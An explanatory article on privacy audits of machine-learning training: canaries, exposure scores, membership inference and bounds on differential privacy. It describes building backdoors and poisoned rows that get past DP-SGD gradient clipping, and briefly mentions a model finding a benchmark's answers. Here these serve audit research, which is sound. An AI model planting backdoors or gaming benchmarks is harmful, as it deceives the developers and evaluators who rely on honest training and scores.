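# Canaries and Privacy Audits as Tools for Tracing How Training Data Shapes Model Behaviour

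## Training influence, differential privacy and the logic of an audit

Training data influence is the effect that particular examples have on the model a developer trains with them. Measuring it means working out how the model would differ if its developers had left those examples out. A hospital that fine-tunes a language model on patients' letters has reason to do this because the model may reveal some of the letters. A company whose chatbot has started giving hostile replies may also want to know which training data caused them. For the hospital's question, privacy researchers have an unusually exact method called a privacy audit. They make up records, known as canaries, and add a random selection of them to the training data. Then they test whether anyone could tell from the finished model which canaries were included, and use the success rate to calculate a statistical lower bound on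 leakage.

### Why one model is not enough

Training data attribution is the field that estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a model's output. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write its basic quantity as a subtraction. Take a dataset D, an example z in it, and some measurement m of the trained model, such as its error on a test question. Then:

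influence of z = m(model trained on D) − m(model trained on D without z)

Training on D can produce many different models, because developers start from random weights and feed in the examples in random batches. Each run is one draw from a distribution of models. If a developer deletes a document, retrains, and gets a politer chatbot, the change may be due to the deletion or to chance. A developer with only one model has no second draw to compare it with, and so cannot separate the effect of the data from chance. *f-INE* (2025) points out that influence scores that ignore this randomness are inconsistent, so developers cannot rely on the model changing predictably when they remove the high-scoring examples.

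The remedy is to average over many models. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) define the memorisation of a document as the average accuracy on it of models trained with it, minus the average accuracy of models trained without it. They took three large text collections, cut each to about two million documents, and trained 400 small language models per collection, each on a random quarter of the documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the same 400 models could be used to measure the memorisation of every document in the collection. One news item in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted its words far better than the others did. A boilerplate notice about stock options scored only 0.04, because models trained without it had learned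 the same text from near-copies elsewhere in the collection and could still predict it fairly well.

Measuring influence by the average prediction can still miss changes in how much predictions vary. In a toy regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary far more from run to run. That point has little influence by the usual measure, but it would matter to a developer who worries about the occasional bad run.

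Training a model four hundred times is practical at 112 million parameters but not at the scale of a frontier model. Influence functions avoid this retraining by using a trained model's gradients and the curvature of its loss to estimate the effect of removing an example from the training data. Researchers have applied the method to a model with 52 billion parameters, but it only approximates the effect that retraining would measure directly.

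### A cap on influence

Differential privacy (DP), which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, comes at the problem from the other side. Instead of measuring how much a record influenced the model, it limits how much any record could have. In the form that Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, use, a randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by the addition or removal of one person's data, and for any set S of possible outcomes:

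P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any event, such as "the model completes this phone number correctly", by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The probabilities are over the randomness of training, so the definition compares distributions of models, and a single model is not enough to make that comparison. With ε and δ both at 0, the record makes no difference. With δ still at 0, the record can multiply a probability by up to about 2.7 when ε is 1, and by up to about 3,000 when ε is 8.

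The standard way to train a model under such a guarantee is DP-SGD, which clips each record's gradient (its contribution to the change in the weights) and then adds random noise. The noise reduces accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 summary of results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. In that summary, the best private models reached about 60 percent accuracy at ε near 1 and needed ε near 8 to pass 80 percent, while models trained without privacy protection exceed 99 percent. Many practitioners therefore settle for a large ε and hope that the real leakage is smaller than the proof allows.

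Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed differential privacy, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Vendors now market software as differentially private, and *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives organisations a way to assess their claims.

### From guessing to a number

Membership inference means guessing from a trained model whether a given record was in its training data. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model was trained on dataset D, and the alternative is that it was trained on D plus the record x. The attacker computes a score, such as how well the model predicts x, and guesses that x was included if the score exceeds a threshold.

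Two numbers describe the result. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of included records that the attacker calls included. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of excluded records that the attacker calls included. If the audit uses one record and many training runs, both rates are shares of runs instead. Guessing by coin toss gives the same figure for both.

Measuring the false positive rate requires a control group. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had a language model write unusual emails, planted 3,000 of them in the fine-tuning data, and held back another 3,000 from the same source. Each canary's score was its log-probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under the original model, so that text did not score highly merely because it was easy to predict. If the two groups had come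 from different sources, an attacker might have told them apart by style alone, and the audit would have reported leakage where there was none.

The step from these rates to ε is short. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker answers "in". Then the TPR is the probability that training with x produces a model in S, and the FPR is the probability that training without x does. Put both into the definition of differential privacy and the result is the constraint that Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, state as:

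TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Set δ to 0, divide by the FPR and take logarithms:

ε ≥ ln(TPR / FPR)

Suppose an attacker has a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.05. The ratio is 12, and ln 12 is 2.48. If those are the true rates, the algorithm's ε must be at least 2.48, so a vendor who promised an ε of 2 has not met that guarantee.

These rates are only estimates, and Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, warns that the ratio is not a valid bound until it is corrected for sampling error. Suppose the figures came from 100 models trained with the record and 100 trained without it. Replacing the TPR with its lowest plausible value and the FPR with its highest, at an overall confidence of 95 percent, lowers the bound from 2.48 to about 1.5. The audit then no longer contradicts the vendor's promise of 2, though an audit with more runs might.

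The ratio also detects leaks that affect too few people to raise overall accuracy much. An attacker who recognises only 1 percent of included records, and wrongly flags one excluded record in 10,000, is right barely more than half the time. But the ratio is 100, which gives an ε of at least 4.6.

An attacker's threshold is adjustable, and many auditors have tried several and reported whichever gave the largest bound, which means choosing the hypothesis after seeing the data. In simulations where they knew the true answer, Dorseuil and colleagues found that bounds picked this way exceeded the truth up to 19 percent of the time, though they should do so at most 5 percent of the time. When they recomputed published audits that had picked thresholds this way, valid methods gave bounds between 5 and 93 percent smaller. In the worst case, a reported ε of 0.54 shrank to 0.04. Part of the drop occurs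 because the valid methods are conservative, so the old figures remain informative as estimates, but they should not be treated as certified bounds.

### Floors and ceilings

A proof about DP-SGD gives an upper bound on ε and an audit gives a lower bound, because the definition of differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible event. To show that ε is at least 2.48, an auditor needs only one dataset, one canary and one attack that together reach the ratio of 12. Showing that ε is at most 2.48 requires ruling out a higher ratio for every dataset, record and attack, including those nobody has tried. Experiments cannot do that, but a proof can if the software does what the proof assumes.

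Software that claims to provide differential privacy often fails to deliver the guarantee it states. Cebere and colleagues examined 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations of their stated guarantees. They mostly recorded what the programs did internally and replayed it on neighbouring datasets, because an audit that looks only at outputs can show that a guarantee is false without showing where the bug is. The logic of refutation is still that a claim is almost certainly wrong when a valid lower bound on the privacy loss exceeds the claimed upper bound.

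Experiments by Modi and colleagues show why an audit that finds nothing should not be taken as good news. They added a filter to DP-SGD that regularly discards the training examples with the most extreme gradients, and they proved that the filter leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged. They then audited models with a proven ε of 10, training 200 with a canary and 200 without. With one especially detectable canary, the audits gave an ε of 3.46 on handwritten digits and 2.93 on CIFAR-10 without the filter. With the filter, both fell to 0, although the proven bound was still 10.

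The zeros may mean that the filtered algorithm leaks less than the theory predicts. Or the audits may be failing to detect leaks, since a filter that removes outliers will tend to remove canaries, which auditors design to be outliers. Modi and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and their results are consistent with both.

HAMP, an older defence, disguises how confident a model is in its predictions, which weakens attacks that rely on confidence. A reassuring result against those attacks can badly mislead. Modi and colleagues reproduced an attack that uses only the predicted labels, and it identified 28.5 percent of the planted records at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

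Several teams have reported audits of DP-SGD whose lower bounds on ε nearly reach the proven upper bound, though usually with hundreds or thousands of training runs. Some of that closeness came from the way thresholds were picked. Dorseuil and colleagues found that, after correcting for this in one prominent audit, the lower bounds fell from 78 to 88 percent of the proven ε to between 46 and 75 percent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) concluded that audits of DP-SGD were still far from being both efficient and tight.

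### The other kind of canary

The word "canary" has a different meaning in benchmarking, where a "canary string" is a unique sequence of characters put into test files so that developers can find those files and filter them out of the training data. The BIG-bench collection of language-model tasks popularised the practice in 2022, and it is still in use. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), a post about a model that found a benchmark's answers, ends with a section headed "Canary string".

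The two uses are easy to confuse, and *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) covers both with a single definition. They overlap somewhat, because a model that can reproduce the BIG-bench string from memory has trained on some text that contains it. The LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both do this. But people have also copied the string into blog posts and online discussions, so this does not show that either model trained on the benchmark's questions. Google, for example, filters out the questions but not the canary strings. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) also notes that the string does not protect a benchmark from a developer who wants a flattering score, since the developer can ignore it.

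In a privacy audit, canaries are part of an experiment. The auditor chooses at random which ones go into the training data and holds back matching ones as controls. A benchmark's canary string is only a label. It isn't included at random and has no held-back control, so an auditor can't use it to estimate the false positive rate needed to bound privacy loss.

### Behaviour as the thing to trace

Training data can leave more in a model than a phone number. A backdoor is a behaviour that training has tied to a trigger in the input, so that it appears only when the trigger is present. For example, a coding model might write sound programs until a request contains a certain phrase. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many inputs, such as flattery or hostility. A value, in a model, is a standard that its choices follow across different situations, even when the situation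 is unfamiliar or following the standard has disadvantages. This definition describes only the model's choices and leaves open whether the model cares about anything.

The algebra of an audit applies unchanged to all three. S can be any set of models, including the set of models that flatter their users. If 60 percent of training runs with a certain document produced such a model, and 5 percent of runs without it did, then ε would again be at least 2.48 before correction for sampling error. However, a disposition may take hundreds of documents to instil, and ε grows in proportion to their number. An ε of 2 for one record becomes 200 for a hundred, a guarantee too weak to rule anything out.

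Auditors have started to plant things other than secrets. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a test in which the auditor gives a few training examples wrong labels, checks that the trained model has learned them, and then tries to reverse the learned answers with small changes to the input. The test measures resistance to tampering, not leakage. Mitchell and colleagues note that a canary can also slightly shift the mix of words and concepts across a whole body of text that a model generates, even if none of the canary's sentences appear in it. To detect the shift, they fine-tuned a second model on the generated text and audited that model.

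Can an auditor plant data at random, measure a change in a model's behaviour, and quantify the influence at a stated level of confidence? With a secret, the auditor knows exactly what was planted and can compare it with secrets that were held back. It is much less clear what the planted item and the held-back items would be for a backdoor, a disposition or a value.

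## Planted secrets and the exposure score

A random secret is the easiest thing for an auditor to plant, because its control group is every other secret the auditor could have drawn. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) built a test on this idea in *The Secret Sharer*, and auditors still use it. They added one sentence to the Penn Treebank, five megabytes of financial news: "My social security number is 078-05-1120". They then trained a small neural network to predict the text one character at a time, and stopped before it began to overfit. When they typed the sentence as far as "078-", the model's most likely continuation was the rest of the number.

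### Ranking the secret

Carlini and colleagues measured this by choosing a format with blanks in it, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits. They filled the blanks at random, inserted the result in the training data, trained the model, and computed the probability the model gave each of the billion possible numbers. In one run, the planted number, 281265017, ranked first. The second-ranked number differed from it by one digit and was about 15 times less likely.

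The score they derived from the ranking is called exposure. If n is the number of candidates, then:

exposure = log₂(n) − log₂(rank)

Each additional point of exposure means the secret's rank has halved. First place among a billion gives an exposure of about 30, and a place in the middle gives 1, the typical score of a number absent from the training data. The formula comes from counting guesses. Someone without the model needs about n/2 guesses to find the secret among n candidates, while someone who works down the model's ranking needs as many guesses as the secret's rank. The base-2 logarithm of the first count divided by the second equals the exposure minus 1, and Carlini and colleagues dropped the 1 for convenience.

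A high likelihood alone is no evidence that a model has memorised a phrase. Any decent language model assigns a higher likelihood to "Mary had a little lamb" than to four unrelated words, whether or not it trained on either. Planting a random number avoids this problem. All billion numbers had the same chance of selection, and nothing else in the news text indicates which one was chosen, so if the model gives the planted number a much higher likelihood than the others, the planting is the only plausible cause. A developer might want a model to learn a useful phrase, but learning the number can't help it predict any other text. Carlini and colleagues call this unintended memorisation.

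A high exposure does not mean that the model will produce the secret unprompted. In the run above, the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, although the secret began with 2. Anyone who simply took the likeliest digit at each step would have missed it. Carlini and colleagues therefore wrote a search algorithm that compares whole sequences, and in one model it found a nine-digit secret with about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. Across many models, the search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (They estimated exposure by fitting a curve to a sample of candidates, so the figure can go slightly above the true maximum of 30.)

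### From news text to Smart Compose

Even well-trained models memorise planted secrets. When Carlini and colleagues tracked exposure during training, it rose while the model was still improving and peaked when the error on unseen text was lowest. Weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting, had no effect on it. DP-SGD reduced exposure from 31.0 without privacy protection to 1.1 at an ε of 0.65, though prediction error rose considerably. Exposure fell to 2.8 even at an ε of one billion, which is too large to give a useful privacy guarantee, so a little clipping and noise was enough to stop this particular attack.

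The amount of memorisation varied widely between systems. In an English–Vietnamese translation model with 100,000 training sentences, inserting the secret once made it about a thousand times more likely than chance, and inserting it four times led the model to memorise it completely. The most accurate configuration of a model trained on Wikipedia text memorised a string of eight random words well enough for extraction after five insertions, while others of similar accuracy memorised much less. Developers who measure exposure can therefore choose a configuration that memorises less at similar accuracy.

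These secrets were all artificial. To check the method on real ones, Carlini and colleagues trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees who had sent social security or credit card numbers. Their search recovered three of the ten numbers they tested.

Their largest test was on Smart Compose, Google's system for suggesting how to finish a sentence in an email. Its language model was trained on billions of word sequences from the emails of millions of users. The canaries were strings of five or seven random words. The attacker knew the first two and last two words and had to guess the rest. The team inserted the canaries between one and 10,000 times. Rare canaries left no measurable trace, and even 10,000 insertions gave an exposure of only 10. That puts the canary in the top thousandth of the candidates, which is still far too low for the search to have found it.

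Carlini and colleagues attribute the low scores to the quantity of other data. *Hubble* (2025), a suite of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, supports this for modern pretraining. Its developers planted passages, biographies and test questions in corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model processes). Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus, so a password that appears once is safer in the larger corpus.

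### From exposure to a bound on ε

Exposure is a rank, but a privacy audit needs a true positive rate and a false positive rate. Jagielski shows how to get from one to the other. The auditor plants many canaries, holds back n reference strings from the same source, and ranks each canary among the references. The auditor then uses the median canary score as a threshold and guesses "included" for every string that the model predicts better than the median canary.

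Half the canaries pass the threshold by construction, so the TPR is 0.5. The FPR is the share of references that pass it, which is 2 to the power of minus the median exposure. The bound from the previous section, ε ≥ ln(TPR / FPR), becomes:

ε ≥ ln 2 × (median exposure − 1)

Suppose there are 1,024 references and the median canary ranks 32nd. Its exposure is 10 − 5 = 5, so ε is at least 0.693 × 4, or 2.77. Calculating from the rates gives the same bound, because 32 of 1,024 is about 3.1 percent, 50 percent is 16 times that, and ln 16 is 2.77. If the auditor inserted each canary four times, this bound applies to the influence of four records together, and by group privacy the bound for one record is a quarter of it, 0.69. Both bounds still need correcting for sampling error.

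Jagielski prefers the median exposure to the mean because outliers, which are common in canary experiments, affect it less. An auditor who reports the mean should compare it with about 1.44, its value under pure guessing, rather than with 1. The number of references also caps the result. With 1,024 references, no exposure can exceed 10, so the median cannot give a bound above 6.24, however badly the model leaks.

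### Canaries that are easier to detect

For years, canary tests found little memorisation in large language models, while other researchers kept extracting training text from the same models. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) trace this contradiction to the choice of canary. Developers planted random tokens, whereas the researchers extracting text found whatever was easiest to extract.

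Their own canaries attach a secret, usually a single token, to other text. The secret may be one of the rarest tokens in the dataset, part of a pair that seldom occurs together, a token that the model rates as unlikely, or a new token added to the vocabulary for the purpose. If a token occurs nowhere else, only the canary trains the model to predict it, so the effect is easy to detect. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, their designs reached a TPR of 49.6 percent at an FPR of 1 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for the earlier approach. Before sampling correction, these rates imply an ε of at least 3.9 for their designs and at least 1.4 for the earlier approach. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) later found the same order in pretraining in *Train Once, Answer All*, with rare tokens the easiest to memorise and random ones the hardest.

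Panda and colleagues also audited models that they had trained with DP-SGD to a proven ε of 4. Across four set-ups with GPT-2, new-token canaries gave an average lower bound of 0.97 at 95 percent confidence, while random canaries gave 0.09, which would have suggested almost no leakage from the same training procedure. The higher bound depended on passing each canary through training about 100 times. With only about one pass per canary, the bound was zero. (The proven ε already covers repeated passes over one record, so no division by 100 is needed.) The audit rested on 100 guesses, and even if all of them had been correct, it would have certified a lower bound of only 2.99 at 99 percent confidence.

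Stranger canaries are not always better. Mitchell and colleagues had a language model write canary emails at different temperatures. A higher temperature makes its choice of words more random. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. With very few added weights, nearly normal emails were the easiest to memorise. With more added weights, the best canaries were more random. Completely random tokens did well only when the model had more capacity or saw them more often. In a test with a very small amount of DP-SGD noise, only the model-written canaries revealed leakage above the level the researchers consider worrying.

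Other researchers use an optimiser to design canaries. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports lower bounds that are several times higher in some cases for image classifiers. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) adds a penalty to reduce how much canaries weaken one another's scores. These methods help audits measure the worst case, which differential privacy promises to cover, but not the typical case. A hospital that plants an invented token learns how much its training procedure can leak, but little about how much of an ordinary patient's letter it does leak.

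### The same secret with a different score

Exposure depends heavily on how the auditor plants the canary, even when the canary itself stays the same. The most thorough evidence comes from *Unmasking the Secret Code*, by Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026). They fine-tuned models on tasks such as rewriting emails and sorting bank customers' queries. In these text experiments, each canary contained a four-digit code that the model had to include in its reply. They ranked the code against all 10,000 possibilities, so the maximum exposure was 13.29.

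Repetition had the expected effect. In one small model, canaries that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 4, and those that appeared 16 times reached the maximum. But the timing of the appearances mattered as much as their number. These are the median exposures for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, when every canary appeared eight times:

| Part of training | Constant learning rate | Decaying learning rate |
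|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

The learning rate sets the size of each update to the model's weights. When it stays constant, later training partly overwrites the early canaries but not the late ones. When it decays towards zero, the late canaries hardly change the weights. *Hubble* recommends putting sensitive data early in pretraining, because its models could then forget it. In this fine-tuning run, where the rate decayed, following that advice would have made the model memorise the sensitive data more strongly.

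A canary's exposure also depended on the other canaries in the run. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the others also appeared four times, but reached the maximum in runs that mixed several doses. Those runs also differed in total canary appearances, so Schwarzschild and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on Qwen3-4B. They moved a second group of 64 canaries from just after the first group to just before it and changed nothing else. Exposure rose for 86 percent of the first group, with a median increase of 4.77, and they do not know why.

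Exposure depended most on whether the code appeared in the input, the text that the model reads before it replies. The reply always contained the code. When the training input also contained it, GPT-OSS-20B had a median exposure below 1.2 after 64 appearances, measured with the code hidden from the input. When "[redacted]" replaced the code in the training input, exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances. A model that can copy the code from the input can produce it without memorising it. Schwarzschild and colleagues confirmed this by putting a different code in the input. The model trained on visible codes reproduced the new code every time.

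Leaving the code in the test prompt makes copying look like memorisation. Training with the code visible in the input and then testing with it hidden gives a low score, which would falsely reassure a hospital whose real training examples ask the model to supply details missing from the input. A high score from a properly controlled test is still evidence of leakage under any of these conditions, but a low score may only reflect when the canaries appeared in training, what other data surrounded them, or the fact that the code was visible in the input.

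### Recall and conduct

Exposure measures how strongly a model favours one known string over possible alternatives. Training can also change a model in ways exposure does not measure, as in a small example from Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments. In some runs, they wrote the code in the input as a binary number. Before fine-tuning, two Qwen models could not convert any of the binary codes in the test. Afterwards, they gave the right answer for all 64 codes they had trained on. For 256 new codes, they almost never got the whole answer right, but they got the first digit right at least 220 times.

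The models had partly learned a way of responding to a kind of input, in this case converting a binary number. When the number was hidden, models trained this way reproduced none of the planted codes. No test that hides the number could have detected the new skill, because the models need a number to convert. Exposure is even less useful for a disposition such as flattery, because there is no planted string to rank.

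## A planted backdoor as a test of private training

To audit a way of responding, an auditor needs a yes-or-no test of what the model does. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) used such a test in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*. They planted a backdoor in the training data of small classifiers, trained them with DP-SGD, and counted how many of the trained models showed it. Other researchers had already proposed differential privacy as a defence against poisoned data, because it limits how much a few bad records can change the model. Jagielski and colleagues used that limit in reverse to audit privacy. If a few records noticeably change the trained model, ε cannot be very small.

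### Counting backdoored models

The audit starts with an ordinary dataset, such as photographs of T-shirts and trousers. The auditors copy it and replace k rows of the copy with poisoned ones. In a classic backdoor attack, a poisoned row is a photograph with a small white square in one corner and a label the attacker chose. A model that learns to connect the square with the label will give that label to other photographs with the square, while classifying normal photographs as before.

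To decide whether a model has the backdoor, the auditors measure how well it predicts the attacker's label when the trigger is present. The model passes the test if its score is beyond a threshold. Jagielski and colleagues chose the threshold by training 500 models on each dataset and looking for the value that gave the largest bound. They then trained 500 new models on each dataset and counted how many of these passed.

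Because the count uses fresh models, the procedure avoids the selection bias that Dorseuil and colleagues found in later audits. They also found that splitting the runs more efficiently would have raised the procedure's bounds on the clothing photographs by up to 40 percent.

Suppose there are two poisoned rows, and 450 of the 500 poisoned models pass, compared with 50 of the 500 clean ones. The observed pass rates are 0.90 and 0.10. The usual way to account for sampling error is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is based on the exact binomial distribution. Its lower limit for the poisoned models is about 0.86, the pass rate at which 450 or more would pass only 0.5 percent of the time. Its upper limit for the clean models is about 0.14, the rate at which 50 or fewer would pass only 0.5 percent of the time. The two limits hold together with at least 99 percent confidence.

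If p₀ is the lower limit for the poisoned models and p₁ the upper limit for the clean ones, the audit's lower bound on ε is:

ε_LB = ln(p₀ / p₁) / k

In the example, this is ln(0.86 / 0.14) / 2, or 0.91.

### Why the formula divides by k

Differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one record, but these two differ in k. Group privacy extends the guarantee to cover the difference. Imagine poisoning the clean dataset one row at a time. Each replacement can multiply the probability that a trained model passes by at most e^ε, so k replacements can multiply it by at most e^(kε):

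P[pass, k poisoned rows] ≤ e^(kε) · P[pass, clean data]

Taking logarithms and dividing by k gives the audit's formula, which sets δ to 0. If δ is positive, each replacement adds another δ and multiplies the earlier ones by e^ε, so the total allowance is δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). Jagielski and colleagues solve that version numerically, but including δ makes little difference when the pass rates are far above it.

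They also count two datasets as neighbours if replacing one row turns one into the other, whereas under the definition given earlier the change is adding or removing a row. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so values of ε under the two conventions are not directly comparable.

The guarantee covers failing the test as well as passing it, so comparing failure rates sometimes gives a better bound without any more training. If 80 percent of poisoned models and 40 percent of clean ones pass, the ratio of the pass rates is 2. In that case, 60 percent of clean models and 20 percent of poisoned ones fail, so the ratio of the failure rates is 3. With one poisoned row and before sampling correction, the bound rises from 0.69 to 1.10.

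### A ceiling set by the number of models

Even perfect detection gives a limited bound. If all 500 poisoned models pass and no clean model does, the observed ratio is infinite, but the Clopper-Pearson limits are not. At 99 percent confidence they solve:

p₀^500 = 0.005, so p₀ = 0.98946

(1 − p₁)^500 = 0.005, so p₁ = 0.01054

The logarithm of their ratio is 4.54, which is the highest bound the audit can certify with one poisoned row, even if the training algorithm provides no privacy. With eight poisoned rows, the maximum falls to 0.57.

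When no clean model passes, p₁ is roughly 5.3 divided by the number of clean models, so doubling the number of models raises the ceiling by only about 0.69. Certifying an ε of 8 with one poisoned row would take about 16,000 models on each dataset, even with perfect detection. The need to train so many models is a major reason later auditors turned to randomising many canaries within a single training run.

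### Getting a backdoor past gradient clipping

The white-square backdoor was a poor audit. On the clothing photographs, it gave a lower bound on ε of at most 0.11, even when Jagielski and colleagues clipped the gradients but added no noise. Clipping alone doesn't guarantee any finite ε, so the audit missed nearly all of the possible leakage.

The reason is easiest to see in logistic regression, which classifies an input by a weighted sum of its features. The gradient from a poisoned row is the input itself multiplied by a number that grows with the model's error on that row. An ordinary attack tries to make this number large, because doubling it halves the number of poisoned rows needed for the same effect. Clipping removes this advantage by shrinking any gradient that exceeds a fixed length.

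Clipping leaves a gradient's direction unchanged, however, and the improved attack, ClipBKD, exploits this. A small push to the model's weights is easiest to detect in a direction where normal training examples move them little. The best direction would change as the model trains, so Jagielski and colleagues minimise an upper bound on this movement that holds throughout training and depends only on the data. They use singular value decomposition, which ranks directions in the dataset by how widely the data spread along each. The poisoned input is the direction with the least spread, scaled to the length of a normal input. They give it the label to which a previously trained model assigns the lowest probability and insert k identical copies into the training set.

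The test measures how much more strongly a model favours the planted label on this input than on a blank one. This is still a planted response, but it is narrower than the original backdoor because ClipBKD ties it to one artificial input, whereas an attacker can put a white square on any photograph.

### What the audit found

ClipBKD gave higher bounds than membership inference on every dataset and model that Jagielski and colleagues tried. On Purchase-100, a dataset of shoppers' purchase records, ClipBKD gave a lower bound of 0.46 for a two-layer neural network trained with a theoretical ε of 4, and membership inference gave 0.04. The difference is partly due to the choice of records, since the membership test averaged over ordinary records, whereas ClipBKD used records designed to be detectable.

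The bound of 0.46 is still almost nine times smaller than the theoretical value. But earlier work had already improved the proven ε for DP-SGD more than a thousandfold over the simplest analysis, and the audit showed that another improvement of that size was impossible. Each reported bound is the best of four, computed for k = 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each of the four has a 1 percent chance of error, so the guaranteed confidence in the best one is only 96 percent, rather than the stated 99.

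The bounds also depended heavily on the random weights from which training starts. These are the results for two-layer networks trained on the clothing photographs, with the clipping length set to 1:

| Randomness of starting weights | Theoretical ε = 4 | Theoretical ε = 16 | No noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same start every time) | 0.75 | 2.16 | 4.54 |
| Half the usual amount | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
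| Usual amount | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Twice the usual amount | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

All these models had a training accuracy of 96 to 98 percent, so the differences in the bounds do not come from some models failing to learn. Random starting weights make models differ in ways unrelated to the poison, which makes the backdoor's effect harder to detect. Without noise, the audit's bound reached its maximum when every model started from the same weights and fell to 0.09 when the starting weights varied most. The proofs for DP-SGD hold for any fixed starting weights and do not count this randomness as protection. The randomness may provide some real protection, or it may only defeat this particular test. The starting weights mattered less on Purchase-100, where training was longer and used regularisation.

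### How tight later audits became

*Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such low bounds reflected weak attacks or a loose proof by auditing DP-SGD with six attackers of increasing power. The weakest saw only the final model's predictions on an ordinary record, and gave a bound of 0.31 at a theoretical ε of 4 on CIFAR-10. The strongest saw every intermediate model, inserted its own gradients, chose the entire dataset, and set the learning rate to zero so that nothing else moved the weights. It gave a bound of 3.6.

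No developer would train a model this way, but the proof allows it, so the privacy bound is nearly tight for the attacker the proof assumes. Proving a smaller ε for the same algorithm would require restrictions on the attacker. Modi and colleagues point out that developers can often enforce such restrictions by computing the gradients themselves and publishing only the final model.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, obtained high bounds on ordinary datasets with only two training runs. Their auditor sees every update and treats each one as a separate observation, with or without a planted gradient. Because DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, the two sets of scores form two bell curves. The auditor can estimate the distance between the curves from common outcomes, without waiting for the rare errors that a direct count needs:

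μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

Here FNR is how often the auditor misses the planted gradient when it is present, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The auditor replaces both error rates with their upper confidence limits and converts μ to a lower bound on ε. In an idealised test, this method needed 1,000 observations to get close to the true ε, while direct counting needed 100 million. On CIFAR-10 at a theoretical ε of 8, it raised the bound from 3.63 to 5.80. This is the prominent audit mentioned earlier, and its bounds fell considerably when Dorseuil and colleagues corrected its choice of threshold.

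Access to every update mattered a great deal. When the same team trained 2,000 CIFAR-10 models and examined only the finished models, they got a bound of about 1.6 at a theoretical ε of 8.

Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, narrowed this gap by choosing the model's starting weights. They first trained the model without privacy protection on similar data. Ordinary examples then produced small gradients during private training, which made the canary's gradient stand out. At a theoretical ε of 10 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this raised the bound from 3.41 to 6.48. With only 1,000 training digits, the bound reached 7.21. On CIFAR-10, the same method raised the bound from 0.69 to 4.96.

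Each of these audits used 100 models with the canary and 100 without. Direct counting could not have certified more than 3.28 with so few models, so the higher figures depend on the Gaussian method. Annamalai and De Cristofaro also chose their thresholds on the same scores, so their figures are not certified bounds either. Dorseuil and colleagues repeated a related experiment, in which only the model's last layer was trained privately, and the correction lowered the bound from 9.14 to 8.06, which is still close to the theoretical 10.

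### A leak can be certain and the behaviour slight

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues used a many-run audit to check a published training method that claimed an ε of 0.21. They mislabelled one handwritten digit and added a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They then trained 100,000 models with this image and 100,000 without it. Of the models trained with it, 4.922 percent passed the test, as did 0.174 percent of the others. After Clopper-Pearson correction, ε had to be above 2.79, with a probability of error below one in ten billion. The cause was a programming mistake that made the noise too small by a factor equal to the batch size. Tramèr and colleagues note that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim at 99 percent confidence.

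A very slight effect on the models' behaviour exposed this mistake. More than 95 percent of the models trained on the image failed the test. To pass, a model needed a loss below 2.64 on the image, which means giving the planted label a probability of at least about 7 percent, less than the 10 percent expected from a blind guess among ten digits. A model could therefore pass while still classifying the image correctly. The evidence of a leak was overwhelming only because models trained without the image passed so much less often.

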